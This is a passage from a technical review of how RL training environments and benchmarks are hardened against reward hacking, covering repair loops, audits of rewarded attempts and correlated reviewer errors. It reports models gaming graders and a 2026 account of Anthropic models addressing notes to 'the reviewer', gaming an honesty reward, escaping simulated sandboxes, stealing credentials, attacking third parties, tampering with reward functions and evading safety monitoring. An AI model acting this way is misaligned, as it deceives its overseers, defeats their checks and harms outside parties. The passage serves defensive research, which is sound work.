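| Single repair, without checks | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| Full loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

The unchecked repair stopped more attacks than the checked one but rejected more legitimate solutions. The full loop stopped the most attacks and still accepted most legitimate solutions. On the Astropy task, for example, the single repair still used the library function that the hacker could disable. With the grader's code, Opus 5 broke that version in all three attempts and the loop's final version in none.

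The loop also cost more, at about $1.45 a task compared with $0.24, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of repetition. But after two rounds, and at most six attacks per task, Opus 5's success rate was down to 18.3% with only the instruction and 76.8% with the grader's code. Both rates are lower than after the checked single repair, which drew on many more attacks. Later rounds brought smaller gains. Between the fifth and fifteenth rounds, the rate fell from 13.1% to 12.1% with only the instruction and from 72.9% to 63.1% with the grader's code.

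How well the finished tasks resist attack also depends on what the hacker inside the loop can see. When that hacker couldn't read the grader, 25.8% of Opus 5's attacks on the finished tasks succeeded if Opus 5 had only the instruction, and 91.2% succeeded if it had the grader's code. Luna seems to need the code to find loopholes that a stronger model can find without it.

Wang and colleagues also found that a single repair often left a benchmark breakable when they patched the ten benchmarks that their attacker, BenchJack, had broken. The patches almost always stopped the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked again, the share of breakable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. On those four, three rounds of repair brought the share below 10%, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena. The benchmarks that were hard to repair tended to have risky designs, such as running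 the agent and the grader in the same process.

### Keeping legitimate solutions

An earlier version of the loop failed on KernelBench, a benchmark of graphics-processor programs, because it lacked a good check on legitimate solutions. Zhong and colleagues checked each patch only by running the reference, which never uses PyTorch's standard function for loading custom code, although the task's instructions demonstrate that function. The fixer blocked the function along with the exploits, and the loop did not detect the mistake. The final grader stopped every attack in the evaluation but also rejected every legitimate solution.

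The fixer once used its own test to find the problem and narrowed the patch, but the loop then re-imported the broad version from the tasks' shared collection of patches. After the run, the researchers showed the fixer some of the rejected solutions. Its new patch let 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempts and 92% of Claude Opus 4.7's pass, and still stopped all the attacks.

On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues used a model instead of the reference as the solver. Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack rate when given only the instruction fell from 39.2% to 16.7%, but its legitimate solve rate also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer had added a check of intermediate calculations. The check stopped attackers who faked the final status, but it also rejected honest solutions that changed the calculation in a reasonable way.

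The newer loop adds patch review and the stored solutions. When Zeng and colleagues removed both of these checks and the fresh solver, Opus 5's rate of legitimate solves fell from 91.2% to 71.2%. Removing only the stored solutions lowered it to 87.6%, while removing only the patch review or only the fresh solver caused no drop. The checks probably catch some of the same problems.

The fresh solver found at least one fault that the stored solutions missed. In a task to build an image classifier, a patch had shortened the list of outputs, and all 11 stored solutions still passed. The fresh solver's program needed a file that the shortened list left out. The fixer put the file back on the list and kept its new checks.

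Hardening reduced legitimate solves more on SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks. Across the 155 tasks that Zeng and colleagues hardened, the legitimate solve rate fell from 95.3% to 90.3% for Opus 5 and from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The success rate of Opus 5's attacks fell from 90.1% to 35.1% when it had only the instruction, and from 98.9% to 74.2% when it had the grader's code. The Terminal-Bench result is therefore too optimistic for at least this set of model-written environments. Hardening cost about $1.65 a task, which would come to $16,500 for 10,000 tasks, not counting some of the calls to judges and reviewers.

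On 53 KernelBench tasks, the newer loop reduced the success rate of Opus 5's attacks from 93.1% to zero when Opus 5 saw only the instruction, but the attacks still succeeded 81.1% of the time when it saw the grader's code. In one task, the loop stopped because its own hacker, GPT-5.6 Terra, found no more exploits. Opus 5 then found that it could do the work on the main processor, which the grader's timer did not measure. When the loop stops, this shows only that its own hacker found nothing new within three attempts.

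### Repairing environments during training

A developer can also repair an environment after the trained model has found an exploit. Lu and colleagues at Tencent tested this while training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 256 repair tasks with deliberately weak graders. Their system checks the submitted code's behavior for signs of cheating, such as reading the stored answers. A suspicious attempt keeps its reward, so that training does not immediately push the model to hide what it is doing. Qwen3-32B then writes a patch, which must leave the instruction and existing tests unchanged, block the exploit, and accept the reference and earlier good solutions.

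The share of attempts during training that were reward hacking, as measured by a hidden check of the right answers, was 36.9% without repairs and 0.06% with them. The model trained with repairs solved 46.7% of 120 new tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 21.7% for the model trained without them.

Repairing each task separately before training fixed only 9 of the 256 tasks, and cheating spread as before. But that repair step was given only exploits that the untrained 4B model could find, and a dedicated attacker would probably have found more. When the system also copied successful patches to similar tasks, it fixed 192 tasks before training. Reward hacking fell to 0.05%, and the trained model solved 41.7% of the new tasks. Repairing during training without copying patches gave similar results, with 0.30% reward hacking and 44.2% of the new tasks solved. Either change alone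 therefore brought most of the benefit, and combining them raised the share of new tasks solved to 46.7%. The researchers had built the tasks from eight templates, with 32 tasks each, so patches were unusually easy to copy.

Repairs also did not stop a model that had already learned to cheat from cheating on new tasks. Its reward hacking on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps. But after 80 steps of training with repairs, it still cheated in 85.7% of attempts on new tasks with unrepaired graders.

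Lu and colleagues also offer a proof that mistakenly flagging correct work can't lead to a bad patch, because such a patch would have to reject the flagged solution and accept the reference. In the main experiments, correct solutions triggered 448 repair attempts, and the checks rejected every resulting patch.

The proof assumes that a repaired grader treats all correct solutions alike, but `dedupe` shows that this can be false. Suppose the original grader had accepted both lists and tuples, and the system mistakenly flagged a solution that returned a list. A patch that requires a tuple would reject that solution and accept the reference, so it would pass both checks unless an earlier good solution had also returned a list.

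### Faults that these repairs leave in place

Changing the grader can't fix some faults. Zhong and colleagues describe a task that requires overwriting a file several times before deleting it. Inside the task's container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so the grader can't detect whether the model overwrote the file first. Someone would have to redesign the task or give the grader access to the underlying disk.

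False rejections are a more common problem, and neither repair system looks for them. Both start from a successful exploit, so a grader that rejects most correct work but has no known loophole would never trigger a repair. Both keep the instruction fixed, so they can't add a missing requirement. For `dedupe`, the fixer could close both loopholes and leave the tuple check in place. Zeng and colleagues' rules would allow the fixer to relax that check, but every stored solution has to pass the original grader, so none could return a list and expose the fault. Lu and colleagues require existing checks to stay, so their system would preserve the fault.

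## What gets past review before training, and what catches it later?

Some faulty environments get into training even when a developer reviews all of them. In 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using, even though it already had an automated review. Once training has begun, a missed fault can show up in the trained model's behaviour, in transcripts, or when a stronger check examines rewarded attempts. In small experiments, checking a quarter to a third of the rewarded attempts stopped nearly all reward hacking, but those checks were exact tests, not language models.

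### Anthropic's review in 2026

Anthropic described its environment review on 31 August 2026, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The account is self-reported, and outsiders can't check it because the environments and review records are internal.

The company has been building tools to watch for unwanted behaviour in reinforcement learning since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to reward hack it didn't notice until late in training. The tools began as a few classifiers, which sort transcripts into categories, and grew into an automated review of all environments before and during training runs.

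In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had started to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer in the prompt, but the model had begun writing these notes on tasks that didn't. It also gamed a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the model learned these habits, and changed the environments before resuming training.

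A reviewer who reads one environment at a time could easily miss the cause of the notes, because a prompt that mentions a reviewer isn't faulty in itself. The problem became visible only when the model carried the habit over to other tasks. The flaw in the honesty reward is closer to an ordinary loophole, and an attacker told to maximise the reward might have found the same trick.

By spring, Anthropic was making environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to decide on every flagged environment, and staff couldn't filter or fix reward hacks and misconfigurations as fast as they appeared. The company also found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Such training can teach a model to hide its reasoning. Several misconfigurations in the software that runs the environments caused the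 problem, and someone reviewing individual tasks may never check that software.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. One group rebuilt the underlying software, so rewards and environments must now follow an agreed specification, while the people responsible for each environment tested and fixed it. Anthropic also rebuilt the review process, and every repaired environment had to pass it before entering another training run. During the freeze, the company flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfigurations.

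Some of the flagged environments may have passed the earlier review, but others may have been waiting for a person's decision when the freeze began, so the 10% isn't that review's miss rate. It is also hard to compare with the fault rates in open datasets, most of which count only loopholes or only false rejections. It leaves out faults that nobody found, too. For example, if the new review recognised 80% of the faulty environments and all its flags were right, a flag rate of 10% would mean that 12.5% of all environments were faulty and that the 2.5% it missed stayed in use.

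Anthropic acknowledges that its detection still misses some faulty environments. In other cases, the automated monitor correctly flagged an environment but a person dismissed the flag as a false alarm, so the environment stayed in training longer than it should have. The company gives no figure for how often this happened. Real false alarms may be part of the reason, since people who have just seen many of them will probably dismiss the next flag more quickly. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and wants to make its monitors more precise. Attaching a working exploit to each flag would probably also help.

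The summer's incidents led to another pause, in which Anthropic stopped training unreleased models in higher-risk environments for several weeks. It also added a classifier to detect attempts to break out of an environment. Most of the training has resumed, but some environments still await human review. Anthropic also asks the outside organisations that test its models to confirm that every exercise can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task often look for ways around it.

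In a later assessment of four such incidents, Anthropic describes a search through about 481 million transcripts, including some from training environments. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found no other incidents as serious as the four. An earlier search, through about 141,000 transcripts, had missed one of the four. Both searches were for internet access, so they show little about how many graders a model can cheat. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff, for an initial eight weeks.

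OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward. It calls a model reward-seeking if the model forms an idea of its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The notes to "the reviewer" that Anthropic noticed look like an example. A model can think about its grader and still do the task as intended, so such reasoning doesn't prove that an environment is faulty. But a reward-seeking model is probably more likely to find loopholes that reviewers missed.

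### What missed faults can do

Anthropic trained a model the size of its large Opus models on 80 real training environments that could be cheated, to see what a model learns from faulty environments. Monitoring had caught a model cheating in some of them during a real training run, so those faults had got past any checks made before training. Quality reviewers had found the faults in the others.

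The researchers then put the model into simulated security exercises based on real incidents. Another language model made up the results of its commands, so it couldn't do real damage. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked internal and outside systems. In one exercise, it stole credentials and tried to fetch the answer key from Hugging Face. In another, it attacked a third party's systems after describing them as real, although nothing outside the exercise was in scope. In other tests, it tampered with its own reward function, gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Before this training, the same model never made an unauthorised attack in the exercises, and none of the released models that Anthropic tested behaved as badly.

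The misbehaviour was tied to reward, and the model appeared to behave as intended when there was no clear grader and no way to earn a high score by misbehaving. The researchers also found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. The harm is therefore narrower but also harder to notice, because ordinary behavioural tests would show little wrong.

The experiment can't show how many missed faults it takes to produce this behaviour. All 80 environments could be cheated, while Anthropic flagged only a little over a tenth of its production mix. The comparison models also differ from the trained model in more than their exposure to faulty graders. The starting model, for instance, hadn't had the extra training. A clearer test would train a second copy for just as long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments.

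Anthropic suspects that missed faults also contributed to its real incidents, but its later assessment neither confirms this nor rules it out. The assessment looked for the origin of one behaviour, in which Claude explained away evidence that it was on the real internet, and found no single root cause in its training. Some training transcripts contained such reasoning, but it didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments didn't directly reward it. The assessment also identifies a second problem, a willingness to cause harm in order to finish a task. This is closer to what the model trained on the 80 environments did, so missed faults remain a plausible cause of at least this second problem.

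Rajan cites a much smaller effect from a preregistered comparison, apparently the one in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. The comparison used MBPP, a collection of Python problems, and weak tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on problems the models hadn't trained on. Rajan's own study contains no claims about how weak tests affect training.

The MBPP result is compatible with Anthropic's because the MBPP comparison measured how well models solve new problems, while Anthropic measured what models will do to get a high score. A model can become much more likely to cheat and still solve as many new problems as before.

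In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw this when they trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a grader it could cheat. The model cheated in at most 0.3% of its answers to new problems under a method that caught enough of the cheating, and in 49 to 62% under one that caught too little. The researchers detected no difference in how many of the new problems the models solved, so measuring only those scores would have made the loophole look harmless.

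However, weak tests can also reduce what a model learns. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) trained models on software repair tasks with either the original tests or strengthened ones, using 4,889 tasks in each case. The results suggest that the original tests reward behaviour that carries over less well to new tasks. This has to be measured on held-out tasks rather than from training scores, because stricter tests give lower scores to the same work. Repairing real software leaves more room for incomplete solutions than the short problems in MBPP do, which could explain why stronger tests matter more for repair tasks.

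The same experiment shows how a repair can look complete but have no effect. In two of the collections it used, the grader counts only tests from two lists. A new test on neither list never affects the reward, so a reviewer who reads the test files without the lists could wrongly believe that the test had closed a loophole.

### An exploit that appeared during training

Froger and colleagues found a loophole in the grader of Gaia2, their benchmark of errands on a simulated phone, when they used the grader to train a model. The loophole affected search tasks, in which the model looks something up and messages the user the answer. That message is the only action the grader compares with the reference, so the reward depends mostly on the language model that judges the message's text.

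During training, the model learned to fill this message with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. When one task asked which contact appeared in the most calendar events, the message contained template code for counting the events instead of a name. The code overwhelmed the judge, which accepted wrong answers. Froger and colleagues stopped the exploit in later training runs by adding a check on the message's style that works the same way for every task.

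They don't report whether anyone had looked for such an exploit before training. They do test the grader by changing reference actions in ways known to keep them right or make them wrong, but those changes would include a message full of template code only if somebody had thought of it.

The grader's 98% agreement with human labels may not last once training starts. That figure was measured on a fixed sample of attempts, but training shifts the model's attempts towards whatever earns reward. If the grader makes mistakes on only one unusual kind of message, those mistakes will become common if the model learns to write such messages.

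Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) model this process mathematically in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). In their model, exploits contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers. As that share grows, updates tend to push harder towards exploits, unless learning to do the task properly pulls strongly enough the other way. Reward can rise throughout while the number of correct answers falls.

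They also prove that the grader's own records can't reveal the problem. Two versions of a task can have the same grader, even though every answer it accepts is correct in one version and some are wrong in the other. The rewards are the same in both, so training proceeds in the same way and leaves the same record of prompts, answers and scores. A monitor that has only this record therefore can't reliably tell the two versions apart, however much data it collects.

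The proof doesn't rule out finding exploits by reading transcripts. A person or model that understands the task knows what a correct answer looks like, and the grader's record doesn't contain that knowledge. But a developer who watches only reward curves gets no warning when a loophole makes the curves rise.

### Which attempts to check

Often a developer has a better check than the one used for training but lacks the resources to run it on every attempt. Li and colleagues studied how to allocate a limited number of runs of the better check, which they call audits. They audit only attempts that passed the ordinary grader, because the aim is to find exploits among them.

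The main experiment uses programming problems and a model called Qwen3-4B. The ordinary grader has a serious loophole, because a submission can define the test function that the grader runs. The better check is the problem's real test suite. The audits began after 80 steps of training, when 24% of the attempts were exploits.

The choice of attempts matters because GRPO compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If $k$ of $K$ attempts pass and the rest fail, each passing attempt has the advantage

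$$A = \sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}}$$

(The standard deviation here has $K-1$ in the denominator, so the values are slightly smaller than the formula in the first section would give.) With 16 attempts, the advantages are:

| Attempts that pass, out of 16 | Advantage of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0 |

An exploit that is the only passing attempt in a group of 16 is reinforced more than six times as strongly as one that shares its group with 11 other passing attempts. A group with a single passing attempt also needs only one audit. Li and colleagues therefore start with the groups that have the fewest passing attempts, audit every passing attempt in them, and continue until they have checked a third of the passing attempts in the batch.

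The reward for a caught exploit matters just as much. In this experiment, an attempt that passes earns 3.5, and one that runs but fails the tests earns 0.5. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are exploits, the other 12 fail, and an audit catches all four:

| Reward for the caught exploits | Advantage of each exploit | Advantage of each failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5, as if uncaught | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 0.5, as for a failure | 0 | 0 |
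| −2.5 | −1.68 | +0.56 |

Treating the exploits as failures gives all 16 attempts the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the group, but it still learns from the exploits that nobody audited. Giving the exploits a reward of −2.5 instead exactly reverses the original training signal. In general, if passing earns $a$ and failing earns $b$, the reward that does this is $2b - a$.

The next table gives the share of attempts that were exploits in the last 10 of 40 training steps. Ranges cover three runs.

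| Passing attempts audited | Reward for a caught exploit | Exploits at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% |
| A third, chosen individually at random | −2.5 | 46 to 56% |
| A third, in randomly chosen groups | −2.5 | 36 to 52% |
| A third, from the groups with the fewest passes | −2.5 | Near zero |
| All in the 8 groups with the fewest passes | 0.5 | 46% |
| All in the 8 groups with the fewest passes | −2.5 | 0.04% |
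| All | 0.5 | 1 to 21% |

Auditing the groups with the fewest passes stopped the cheating within about ten steps. It needed about half as many audits as the random methods, because fewer attempts pass as exploits disappear, which leaves fewer to audit. Even auditing every passing attempt didn't reliably stop the cheating when a caught exploit counted as an ordinary failure.

The method failed when Li and colleagues audited 10% of the passing attempts instead of a third. Exploits still made up 40% and 45% of attempts at the end of two runs. When they audited 20%, the share was below 0.3% in both. A developer may be able to predict such a failure. Li and colleagues applied each audit method to about 1,000 problems at the start of training and added up the advantages that the exploits would keep. The sign of the total correctly predicted whether cheating would persist or stop in 33 of 39 runs.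 However, calculating the total requires the better check on those problems, and the runs all came from two environments.

In runs where caught exploits counted as failures, cheating spread to problems where most attempts already passed, and the share of exploits in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes then found no more exploits than auditing random groups, which is also a reason to start auditing early.

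The penalties also reduced cheating on new problems. Before the audits began, 15% of the model's answers to held-out problems were exploits, and afterwards at most 0.3% were. By contrast, when Lu and colleagues repaired environments during training, a model that had already learned to cheat kept cheating on new tasks. Their repairs made exploits fail without penalising them further, which may explain part of the difference. Their model had also been cheating far more often when the repairs began.

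### Correcting the update itself

Moya and colleagues change the update directly instead of changing the reward for a caught exploit. Suppose $g$ is the direction in which ordinary training would move the model's parameters, and $h$ is the direction that would make the audited exploits more likely. Their method, *projected audit correction*, adds this to the update:

$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g \cdot h}{g \cdot g}\,g\right)$$

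The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Moving against $h$ makes exploits less likely, but it could also make correct answers less likely if the two are very similar. The second term in the brackets prevents this by removing the part of $h$ that lies along $g$, so the correction doesn't change how fast the share of accepted answers grows. Since every accepted answer is either correct or an exploit, any probability the correction takes from exploits goes to correct answers. This is exact only for very small steps.

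They tried it with Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, on a task of replacing the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The grader checks only the last two digits. Each prompt contains a hint that gets those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so a model can earn the reward by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on 30% correct answers, 30% exploits and 40% answers that the grader rejects.

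After ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With a correction based on audits of every accepted answer, 97.2% were correct. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers gave 95.2%, so auditing the rest added only two percentage points.

A random quarter was enough here, although a random third failed for Li and colleagues. The tasks are very different, but the strength of the correction probably matters too. The methods that failed penalized each caught exploit only as much as they would have if every exploit had been caught, and the many uncaught exploits outweighed those penalties. The strength of projected audit correction can be adjusted, and Moya and colleagues show that partial audits can be enough if the correction outweighs the pressure towards exploits.

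Li and colleagues tested a larger penalty to compensate for the exploits that random audits miss, using Countdown-Code, an arithmetic game in which a model can edit its own problem and test files. They audited 28% of the passing attempts and gave each caught exploit −5.94 instead of −0.8. Exploits fell below 1% of attempts in all three runs, but the model's solve rate on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than that of a model trained by auditing the groups with the fewest passes. On average, the larger penalty discouraged exploits as strongly as a full audit, so the researchers attribute the lower solve rate to randomness, because a few attempts received very large penalties while similar ones received none. The targeted method stayed within about two points of a full audit with 28% as many checks.

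### When the auditor can be wrong

The auditor was a full test suite in the programming experiment and an exact check of the arithmetic in Countdown-Code. Moya and colleagues define an audit as revealing whether the answer is truly correct. None of these auditors was a language model, so the results don't show what would happen if a model reviewed the same share of attempts. Li and colleagues warn that an auditor with blind spots would push the trained model towards those blind spots.

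False alarms could also do harm. Suppose only one of 16 attempts solves a hard problem, and the auditor wrongly flags it as an exploit. With a reward of −2.5, its advantage changes from +3.75 to −3.75, so the model learns to avoid the only correct solution it found. A method that starts with the groups with the fewest passes would audit such problems first. A developer using a model as the auditor might therefore want to confirm the exploits it flags by running code before applying a penalty.

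The tests so far were also easier than the situation the method is meant for. Li and colleagues used two better checks that were both practical to run on everything, and a developer with a reliable check like that would use it as the grader. The models had 3 and 4 billion parameters, and training with audits lasted 40 steps, so cheating could return in a longer run or take other forms in a larger model.

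Audits of rewarded attempts also can't find correct answers that the grader rejected. Moya and colleagues assume that the grader accepts every correct answer, and note that without this assumption the number of correct answers could fall even as exploits disappear. Of the four `dedupe` attempts from the first section, only the sorted tuple earned reward, and an audit would catch it. Changing its reward to −1 would move its advantage from +1.73 to −1.73. The three correct programs, which return lists, would each go from −0.58 to +0.58. But a program that returned an empty list would also earn 0 and get the same +0.58. If all four attempts returned lists, none would pass, so there would be nothing to audit and the tuple check would stay in place.

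## How much does a reviewer add if it misses what the generator missed?

A reviewer can catch only the faults that the generator left in. If the two models tend to miss the same faults, the reviewer will catch fewer of the remaining faults than its general ability suggests.

Suppose the generator lets a possible fault into an environment with probability $a$, and the reviewer would miss that fault with probability $b$. If $r$ is the correlation between the two misses, both models miss the fault with probability

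$$P(\text{both miss}) = ab + r\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

When the misses are independent, $r$ is 0 and the second term disappears. Take $a = b = 0.2$ as an invented example. Both models then miss 4% of possible faults if their misses are independent, and 12% if $r$ is 0.5. With 1,000 possible faults, a correlation of 0.5 gives these numbers:

| | Reviewer would find it | Reviewer would miss it | Total |
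|---|---|---|---|
| Generator avoids the fault | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Generator lets it through | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The reviewer would miss 20% of the 1,000 faults if it saw them all, but it misses 120 of the 200 that reach it, or 60%. The review still removes 80 faults. A reviewer that also missed 20% overall, but independently of what the generator missed, would remove 160.

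### Why planted faults can flatter a reviewer

Developers can test a reviewer by planting faults. If they planted a random selection of the 1,000 faults above, the reviewer would find 80% of them, compared with 40% in real use. The test could overstate the reviewer's performance even more if it used only faults that the generator normally avoids, since the reviewer finds 90% of those (720 of 800). A model asked to plant faults can only plant the ones it thinks of, so its choices probably resemble the faults that the generator avoids.

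A sample of faults that the generator actually let through, and that experts or later training exposed, would give the 40% directly, without an estimate of $r$.

Better models don't necessarily remove the problem. Suppose both models improve until each misses only 5% of possible faults, but $r$ stays at 0.5. They now both miss 2.6% instead of 12%, which is a large improvement, but the reviewer still misses more than half of the faults that reach it. Improving only the reviewer has a more reliable effect on that share. If it misses 5% of all possible faults and the generator still misses 20%, the reviewer can miss at most a quarter of what it receives, even if the generator missed every one of the same faults. (The correlation can't reach 0.5 in this case. Its maximum is about 0.46.)

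### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

Software engineers faced a similar problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a system runs every version and uses the majority answer. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and reports that people are experimenting with many versions again because language models have made programs easy to write. The method works best if the versions fail on different inputs, just as review works best if the reviewer and the generator miss different faults.

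In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, which differed from program to program so that a shared set wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them.

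The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program they had tested extensively. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, the published failure rates would imply only about 127 such inputs (calculated from the paper's data, not reported in the paper).

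Some pairs of programs shared far more failures than that. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two programs had failed independently, we would expect less than one shared failure.

About half of the faults affected two or more programs, according to a preliminary analysis. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds. Others forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused these mistakes.

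One explanation they suggest is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Another is that compilers and tests tend to catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. The second could apply to environments too. If a pipeline has already run the reference solution and discarded the tasks that failed, the faults left for the reviewer may be the ones that models commonly overlook.

The experiment used one problem, fairly short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that extra versions still helped, since majority votes among three of the 27 programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. However, some single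 programs were more reliable than some groups of three.

### Correlation from difficulty alone

The students' programs could fail together without any copying or shared training. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine a large population of programmers. For each input $x$, they define $\theta(x)$ as the share of the population whose programs would fail on it. This works as a measure of how difficult the input is. Two programmers picked independently both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

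$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the result for independent failures. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is positive unless all inputs are equally difficult. So even programmers who work separately will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

The same reasoning applies to review, with possible faults in place of inputs. Suppose, as another invented example, that the generator always avoids two thirds of the possible faults and the reviewer always finds those same faults. Each model independently has a 60% chance of missing each fault in the remaining third. Each model then misses 20% of all faults, and both miss $\frac{1}{3} \times 0.6 \times 0.6$, or 12%. These are the same figures as with a correlation of 0.5 in the first example. The faults that the generator lets through all come from the remaining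 third, so the reviewer misses 60% of them.

Adding reviewers of the same kind also helps less than independence would suggest:

| Reviewers | Faults left if misses are independent | Faults left in the difficulty example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 4% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 0.16% | 4.3% |

Three reviewers in the difficulty example achieve roughly what one independent reviewer would.

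The effect is larger when difficulty is concentrated in a few rare cases. In an example from their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues assume that no program fails on the most common input, which makes up 99% of use. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, and two programs fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes the two programmers are drawn independently from the population. Two language models trained on much of the same data may also share misconceptions, which would raise the correlation between their errors further.

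### Lowering the correlation on purpose

The correlation can be lower if the two sides find different things difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to programs written with different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the probability of a joint failure becomes

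$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. In theory, two methods can therefore fail together less often than if they were independent.

Imagine two equally common types of fault and a generator that misses 35% of one type and 5% of the other. The following invented reviewers each miss 20% of all faults:

| Reviewer's misses on the generator's weak type | On its strong type | Both miss |
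|---|---|---|
| 35% | 5% | 6.25% |
| 20% | 20% | 4% |
| 5% | 35% | 1.75% |

An experiment on railway signalling software found a pattern like the one in the last row. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) analysed results from 63 computer science students, 27 of whom checked code by reading it and 36 by testing the running program. The students worked on two programs, each with eight planted faults taken from real signalling projects. In the second program, 94% of the testers and 15% of the readers missed one fault, while 28% of the testers and 81% of the readers missed another.

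From these figures, the researchers calculated how many faults would remain on average after two separate checks:

| Two checks | Remaining in program 1 | Remaining in program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two people read the code | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two people test the program | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One person reads and one tests | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if their misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

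The mixed pair did best on both programs. On the second, it did better than it would have if the tester's and reader's misses were independent, even though testers were less effective than readers on average. The researchers calculated the table's pair results from individual results, without observing pairs at work, and so assumed that the two checks don't influence each other.

Using different methods to review an environment may also catch faults that a single method misses. Reading the environment, attacking it and corrupting the reference's outputs test for different signs of a fault. For example, Rajan's corrupted outputs exposed five loose graders that the one-shot attacks had not broken. The sample is small, but it suggests that running a second method can be more useful than repeating the first.

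Diversity doesn't make up for every weakness in a reviewer. If the generator misses 20% of faults, a reviewer that misses half of all faults and has a correlation of 0.1 with the generator leaves 12% undetected. The reviewer in the first example, which misses 20% and has a correlation of 0.5, leaves the same share. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues also warn that developers have to measure the correlation in a real project and can't assume it is negative.

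The value of using several reviewers also depends on how a developer combines their findings. Suppose each of three reviewers finds a different third of the faults. Together they find every fault, but a majority vote would reject them all because only one reviewer reports each. If all three found the same third, the vote would at least accept those faults. A developer with diverse reviewers should therefore follow up a fault that only one of them reports, preferably by running an exploit.

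### What overlap says about the faults nobody found

The method of estimating the total number of faults from the overlap between two reviewers' findings is called *capture-recapture* and comes from biology. Researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If few animals in the second group have marks, the population is probably much larger than the number caught. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers began using the method for inspections in 1992.

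Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that software doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions, so its estimates are too low. They propose a correction based on past experience. One reason for the underestimate is that some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose 300 faults follow the same pattern as before: both reviewers find the 200 easy ones, and each independently has a 40% chance of finding any of the 100 difficult ones. On average, each reviewer finds 240 faults, and 216 of these are found by both. The estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, $240 \times 240 / 216$, or about 267. Together the reviewers have found 264 faults, so the estimate implies that about 3 remain, when the actual number is 36.

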